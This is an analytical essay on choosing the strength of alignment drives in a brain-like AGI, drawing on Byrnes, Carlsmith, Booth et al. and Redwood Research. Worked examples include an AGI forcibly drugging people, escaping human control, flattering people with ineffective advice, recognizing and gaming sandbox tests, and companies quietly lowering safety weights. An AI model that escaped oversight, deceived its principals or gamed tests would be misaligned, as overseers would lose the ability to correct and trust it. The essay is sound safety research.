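Designers of a brain-like AGI would have to choose a weight for the alignment drive, and they could set it too high or too low. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes a dialogue in which an optimist argues that a good setting should at least exist for Sympathy Reward. An arbitrarily strong drive would make the agent bliss-maxx and an arbitrarily weak one would have no effect, so at some range of strengths in between, sympathy should matter without overriding everything else. The pessimist objects that this argument isn't airtight and doesn't help much if nobody knows the setting.

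### Whether there is a workable middle

As designers raise the weight on sympathy, the agent's decisions change, one kind at a time. Some changes are welcome, such as starting to help people in ordinary trouble, but others are disastrous, such as starting to drug people by force. A workable setting exists only if all the welcome changes happen at lower weights than any of the disastrous ones. The agent's behavior at the lowest and highest weights doesn't guarantee this order.

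Suppose helping someone relieves 1 unit of suffering but reduces the reward from the agent's other drives by 2 units. The agent will help if the weight on sympathy is above 2. Drugging someone by force would produce 10 units of pleasure, but the agent would also incur a penalty of 40 from its pride in respecting people, so it will do this only if the weight is above 4. At any weight between 2 and 4, the agent helps people without drugging them. If the penalty were only 15, the agent would drug people at any weight above 1.5, so any weight high enough to make it help would also make it drug people. Designers would have to strengthen the pride first, so they can't choose a weight for sympathy on its own.

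The range can also disappear as the agent becomes more capable. If it invents a drug ten times as strong, forcing the drug on someone produces 100 units of pleasure. With the penalty still at 40, the weight must now be below 0.4 to prevent this, but helping still requires a weight above 2. A weight of 3, which was safe before, is now disastrous even though the reward function hasn't changed. The range would remain if the penalty grew with the agent's powers. The penalty from pride might well be larger for wronging a thousand people than for wronging one, but there is no obvious reason it would be larger for a stronger drug.

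Sudden jumps in behaviour are another obstacle. One agent used a weighted sum of its drives to divide ten hours between helping and exploring. As the weight on helping increased, the agent switched from no helping to only helping, so no weight would have produced a moderate amount. Combining the drives with a concave rule would fix this problem.

Byrnes's best evidence for a middle setting is that ordinary people have one. They care about suffering but don't force bliss on anyone. This shows that such a setting can exist at human levels of power. But no human has ever been able to force bliss on billions of people, so the human example is weak evidence about whether the same setting would hold for an agent that could.

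### Caring too much or too little about the future

The truth-seeking AGI that Byrnes favours also needs to care about the future to a moderate degree, since it would escape if it cared too much and neglect what matters if it cared too little. The pessimist suspects that this "happy medium" is vague language hiding a contradiction, but Byrnes tentatively disagrees, because some people seem to have this balance.

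Whether an alignment drive can be strong enough to make the AGI help, but not so strong that it escapes, depends on whether people listen to its advice. Let *c* be how much the AGI cares about a good outcome. Suppose advising people takes an effort worth 1 and gives a 20% chance of that outcome. Escaping and acting alone gives a 30% chance, but the AGI's other motives impose an extra penalty of 10. The AGI will advise people if 0.2*c* is more than 1, so *c* must be above 5. It will prefer to escape if the extra 10 percentage points are worth more than the penalty, so *c* must be above 100. This leaves a wide range, between 5 and 100, in which the AGI will give advice and not try to escape.

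If the AGI becomes capable enough to have a 90% chance of succeeding on its own, it prefers escape once *c* is above about 14. If people also start ignoring its advice, so that advising works only 5% of the time, *c* must be above 20 to make advising worthwhile and below about 12 to prevent escape, so no setting satisfies both. This case is plausible, because Byrnes doubts that people would believe an AGI that recommended something drastic. The people he has in mind for the happy medium have never been in this situation, because they couldn't have taken over the world even if they had wanted to.

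A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested adjusting a different strength, the agent's aversion to risk. The reader argued that an AI that strongly preferred a small, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world would keep cooperating whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied with an example in which the AI earns $500 if people accept its advice on stopping a rogue superintelligence. In this example, making the AI value the certain $500 more discourages rebellion but also encourages it to give advice that people will like but that won't work. Flattery is certain to earn the $500, while honest advice might not. The reader thought Byrnes had underestimated how likely honest advice was to succeed.

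### Trial and error

If a workable setting exists, designers have to find it, and most would start by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers then tested how well the method works on a very small problem.

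Their agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gets hungry whenever it stops eating, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers chose each number from nine values and threw out the combinations that obviously wouldn't work, which left 5,196 functions. They trained ten agents on each one and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores.

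The rankings changed almost completely when the researchers altered the learning algorithm's settings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.07 after they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 after they changed the learning rate. With one reward function, agents averaged about 13,000 well-fed steps over training at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8. Switching to a different algorithm usually scrambled the rankings too.

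A weight that works in a prototype may not work in the next version, even if the task and the reward function stay the same. Developers would presumably change the learning algorithm many times, and each change could upset a balance they had tuned by hand.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward function for the same world. Only 14 wrote one that worked when the food and water were in opposite corners. The rest wrote reward functions whose best policy was not the one they wanted. One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty. The agent's best policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever.

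Most participants rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds up its rewards over time. A designer could easily make the same mistake with an alignment drive. They might feel that helping a person is obviously better than watching clouds, and set the rewards at 5 for helping and 0.1 for clouds, without noticing that the agent gets the reward for watching clouds at every step.

The study also tested for overfitting, where a reward function suits one learning set-up but fails in others. Of the 22 participants whose results could reveal it, 15 had rejected a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's final choice scored 1,031, while a version they had abandoned scored 138,092. This is a fairly loose test, since using three algorithms gives three chances to find a better alternative.

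The study used a single toy world, and some of the participants were undergraduates. But the setup also made the designers' job easier, since they had four numbers to choose, could retrain the agent in minutes, and knew exactly how to score the result. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the agent learn it. Nobody knows how to write the first one for an AGI that is supposed to care about people.

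Trial and error is also better at revealing a weight that is too low than one that is too high. An agent that neglects people will do so in early tests, and its designers will raise the weight until it stops. But an agent with too much sympathy may behave well until it has the means to force bliss on someone. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes hopes that if developers notice in time that trial and error has stopped working, they will find a literature on reward functions to consult, so he is trying to write one.

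### Reading the settings from human personality

People provide many natural experiments in how drives of different strengths turn out. Byrnes thinks personality varies largely because innate social drives and reactions are stronger in some people than in others. For example, people differ in whether they insist on the truth or tell others what they want to hear, and in how much they respect other people's preferences. If researchers could work out which innate drive strengths lead to which adult personalities, designers could copy the strengths found in people they admire.

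He made this his next big project in July 2026. *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025) describes the literature he has to reconcile with his theory as a mountain of disparate data, contradictory theories and old controversies. In a note added in September 2026, he said he had been working on it but hadn't got very far.

A drive can vary in more than its weight, which complicates choosing its strength. *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series by the psychology blogger Slime Mold Time Mold, treats drives as control systems, like thermostats. Two people's systems can differ in how strongly they correct an error and in how large the error must get before they react. Byrnes disagrees with many of the series' details, but the complication applies to his project too.

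Suppose Ann's concern equals the amount of distress she sees. Ben ignores the first 3 units of distress, then reacts twice as strongly as Ann to anything beyond that. When someone's distress is 6, both have a concern of 6 and seem equally kind. At a distress of 2, Ann's concern is 2 and Ben's is 0, so he seems cold. At 20, hers is 20 and his is 34. Ben would score as less caring on a personality test that covered only everyday troubles. A designer who tried to reproduce his character by giving an AGI's concern a lower weight would be making a mistake, because Ben has a higher threshold than Ann and a stronger response above it.

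Byrnes accepts that upbringing and culture also shape adult motives. But his most serious warning is that an AGI would fall outside the human range in some respects even if its drives did not. It would probably have no human body or ordinary childhood, and it might have ten times as many artificial neurons as a brain has real ones. Designers therefore can't just look at people and expect the same from the AGI. They need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce motives, which is much harder.

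His biggest concern about copying social instincts, as of December 2025, was that they might have the desired effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power. The agent might need those conditions for as long as it runs, not just while it is growing up. In his later dialogue, the pessimist points out that people start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee is only one example, and he still depended on other people's cooperation, so we can't infer from him how an agent without that dependence would behave.

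Designers could still use personality research to identify which drives need to balance each other and to make a first guess at their relative strengths. They would then have to test that guess on the AGI itself.

### Tests that go out of date

In a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, designers could run the same agent through the same situation thousands of times and erase its memory after each run, which psychologists can't do with people. They could raise the reward for harming someone until the agent's choice changed, which would directly measure the exchange rates between its drives. Interpretability tools, which read an AI's internal workings, might reveal whether it refused because it cared about the person or because it suspected a test. Such tools don't yet exist for a brain-like AGI, and Byrnes wrote in his to-do list that he knew of nobody building secure test environments,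 although a few people had toyed with the idea.

He also thinks the results would go out of date, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after the tests and the deployed agent would always differ somewhat from the one that passed. In an online discussion, he suggested that even reading the morning newspaper would leave the earlier experiments open to question. A commenter found this too strong, arguing that if researchers had watched the commenter's every thought for a year, one newspaper surely wouldn't make their predictions useless, since most of what is true of an adult today will be true tomorrow.

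Byrnes replied that a better comparison is how a person's values change over years. Employers would want an AGI that can learn whatever a job requires, much as a company founder has to learn about zoning laws one month and brakes the next. The AGI would keep learning indefinitely, and no standard test could cover everything it might become.

Both have a point, and the difference between them is largely one of timescale. Suppose a test finds that an agent's concern for people beats its strongest rival motive by 2 units, and the gap changes by 0.1 units a day. If the changes are random, they would typically take about 400 days to add up to 2 units. If they all favor the rival motive because the agent's work keeps rewarding it, the gap closes in 20 days. Regular retesting would catch a slow drift, but it would help less with a sudden change of outlook and not at all with an agent that had learned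 to recognize the tests.

A sandbox also cannot safely include the situation that matters most, in which the agent really could take over. Designers can stage a fake opportunity, but they have to hope the agent believes it is real.

### How good the balance has to be

Perhaps designers don't need a setting that works in every possible situation. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then about to join Anthropic, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. A dangerous input is one that gives the AI an option to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. The AI's motives can be strange, and can lead to odd behaviour in hypothetical cases, as long as those cases never come up.

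He compares this with image recognition. A program can be good at recognizing cats even if it is fooled by a doctored photograph that wouldn't fool a person. Recognizing cats is also much less demanding than producing the most catlike image possible, because maximizing a concept exposes its flaws. He would like an AI to use its concept of honesty only to recognize and reject dishonest plans, and then choose among the rest on other grounds.

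Carlsmith still has to decide how much weight an AI should give to not lying. An AI that cares too little will lie when enough is at stake, and one that cares too much will be so anxious to avoid anything resembling a lie that it is not much use. He thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea, so the weight has to be finite and suitably balanced.

His standard makes that balance easier to achieve, because designers can change the AI's options as well as its motives. In the example of the AGI that might escape, better security could cut its chance of succeeding on its own from 90% to 30%. If people still listened to its advice, that would raise the upper limit on *c* from about 14 to 100. The lower limit would stay at 5, so the workable range would become about ten times as wide without any change to the drives.

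Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Carlsmith is criticizing, expect a superintelligence to have so many ways to take over that no such restrictions would hold. Carlsmith agrees that a superintelligence with alien motives would be extremely dangerous. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which he wants to use for safety research before anyone builds something stronger. He points out that current chatbots follow instructions fairly reliably in situations unlike their training, and thinks AIs that did this equally well could be enormously useful.

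Much of this hope depends on being able to stop at an intermediate level of capability. Carlsmith suggests making an AI more capable only while it has no options for going rogue, then testing it thoroughly at its new level before giving it any such options. But a brain-like AGI would keep getting more capable as it learned on the job. Byrnes also expects that a useful brain-like AGI would be only a very short step from one that could run the world by itself. If he is right, an AGI would soon encounter inputs that Carlsmith's standard allows designers to ignore at first.

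Carlsmith's standard is still the more useful one for choosing a weight, because no finite set of tests could establish a balance that holds at any level of power. But designers who used it would have to treat the weight as approved only for a particular agent with particular options, and check it again whenever the agent learned something important or gained access to new resources.

### Pressure to turn the drive down

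Even after designers find a good weight for the alignment drive, someone may want to lower it. An agent that stops to help people, or refuses to deceive a customer, will sometimes earn less than one that doesn't. Byrnes thinks such trade-offs are inevitable in AGI. Testing a system before release takes time, keeping people in the loop slows it down, and obeying the spirit of the law rules out some profitable plans. He expects some people to choose less safety and more capability because they are ambitious, optimistic or desperate, for instance to save a dying child or a failing company.

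He therefore asks how large the alignment tax is, the term AI safety researchers use for the disadvantage of a safe AGI compared with an unsafe one. If a safe AGI can do everything an unsafe one can with a little more time or money, the tax is low. If it can't do some of those things however much time it has, the tax is infinite. He would reject a proposal with an infinite tax if the safe AGI also couldn't do superhuman safety research. Otherwise, he thinks a lower tax is better because more people will accept it, just as more people pay a 0.1% tax than an 80% one.

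How much slowdown from the alignment drive is acceptable depends on the competition. Suppose a company is two years from finishing a product and the drive slows it down by 5%, or about five weeks. The company would still be well ahead of a rival that is a year behind, but it would lose its lead to one that is a month behind. In Byrnes's scenario, other groups are at most a year or two behind and quite possibly only a few months, so even a small slowdown could matter.

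Companies could also lower the weight gradually. A company that cut it by 10% with each release would more than halve it in seven releases, though no single cut would look reckless. Byrnes foresees a similar shift from "joyous, generous" AGIs to ruthlessly competitive ones in a world with many AGIs.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, helps explain when making a safety measure less burdensome would matter. It considers a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry. Such a developer will choose the measures that reduce risk most for the burden they impose, so making a measure less burdensome makes it more likely to be used. This is also true of a developer whose own staff bargain for safety and know what to ask for.

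Other developers act mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, so they will choose measures those people can understand and check, even if other measures would be more effective. Redwood Research argues that cost is one of several influences on these developers and may not be the main one.

A commenter argued to Byrnes that a safety setting is most useful if outsiders can tell when a company has changed it. Byrnes agreed that this would help with enforcement, but replied that enforcement is almost never perfect, so it would still matter that companies give up little by keeping the setting. The weight on an alignment drive would be hard to police, because it is a number in private source code that an engineer can change in seconds. Even an inspector who could read it would need to know the size of every other signal, since doubling all the other rewards would weaken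 the drive exactly as much as halving its weight.
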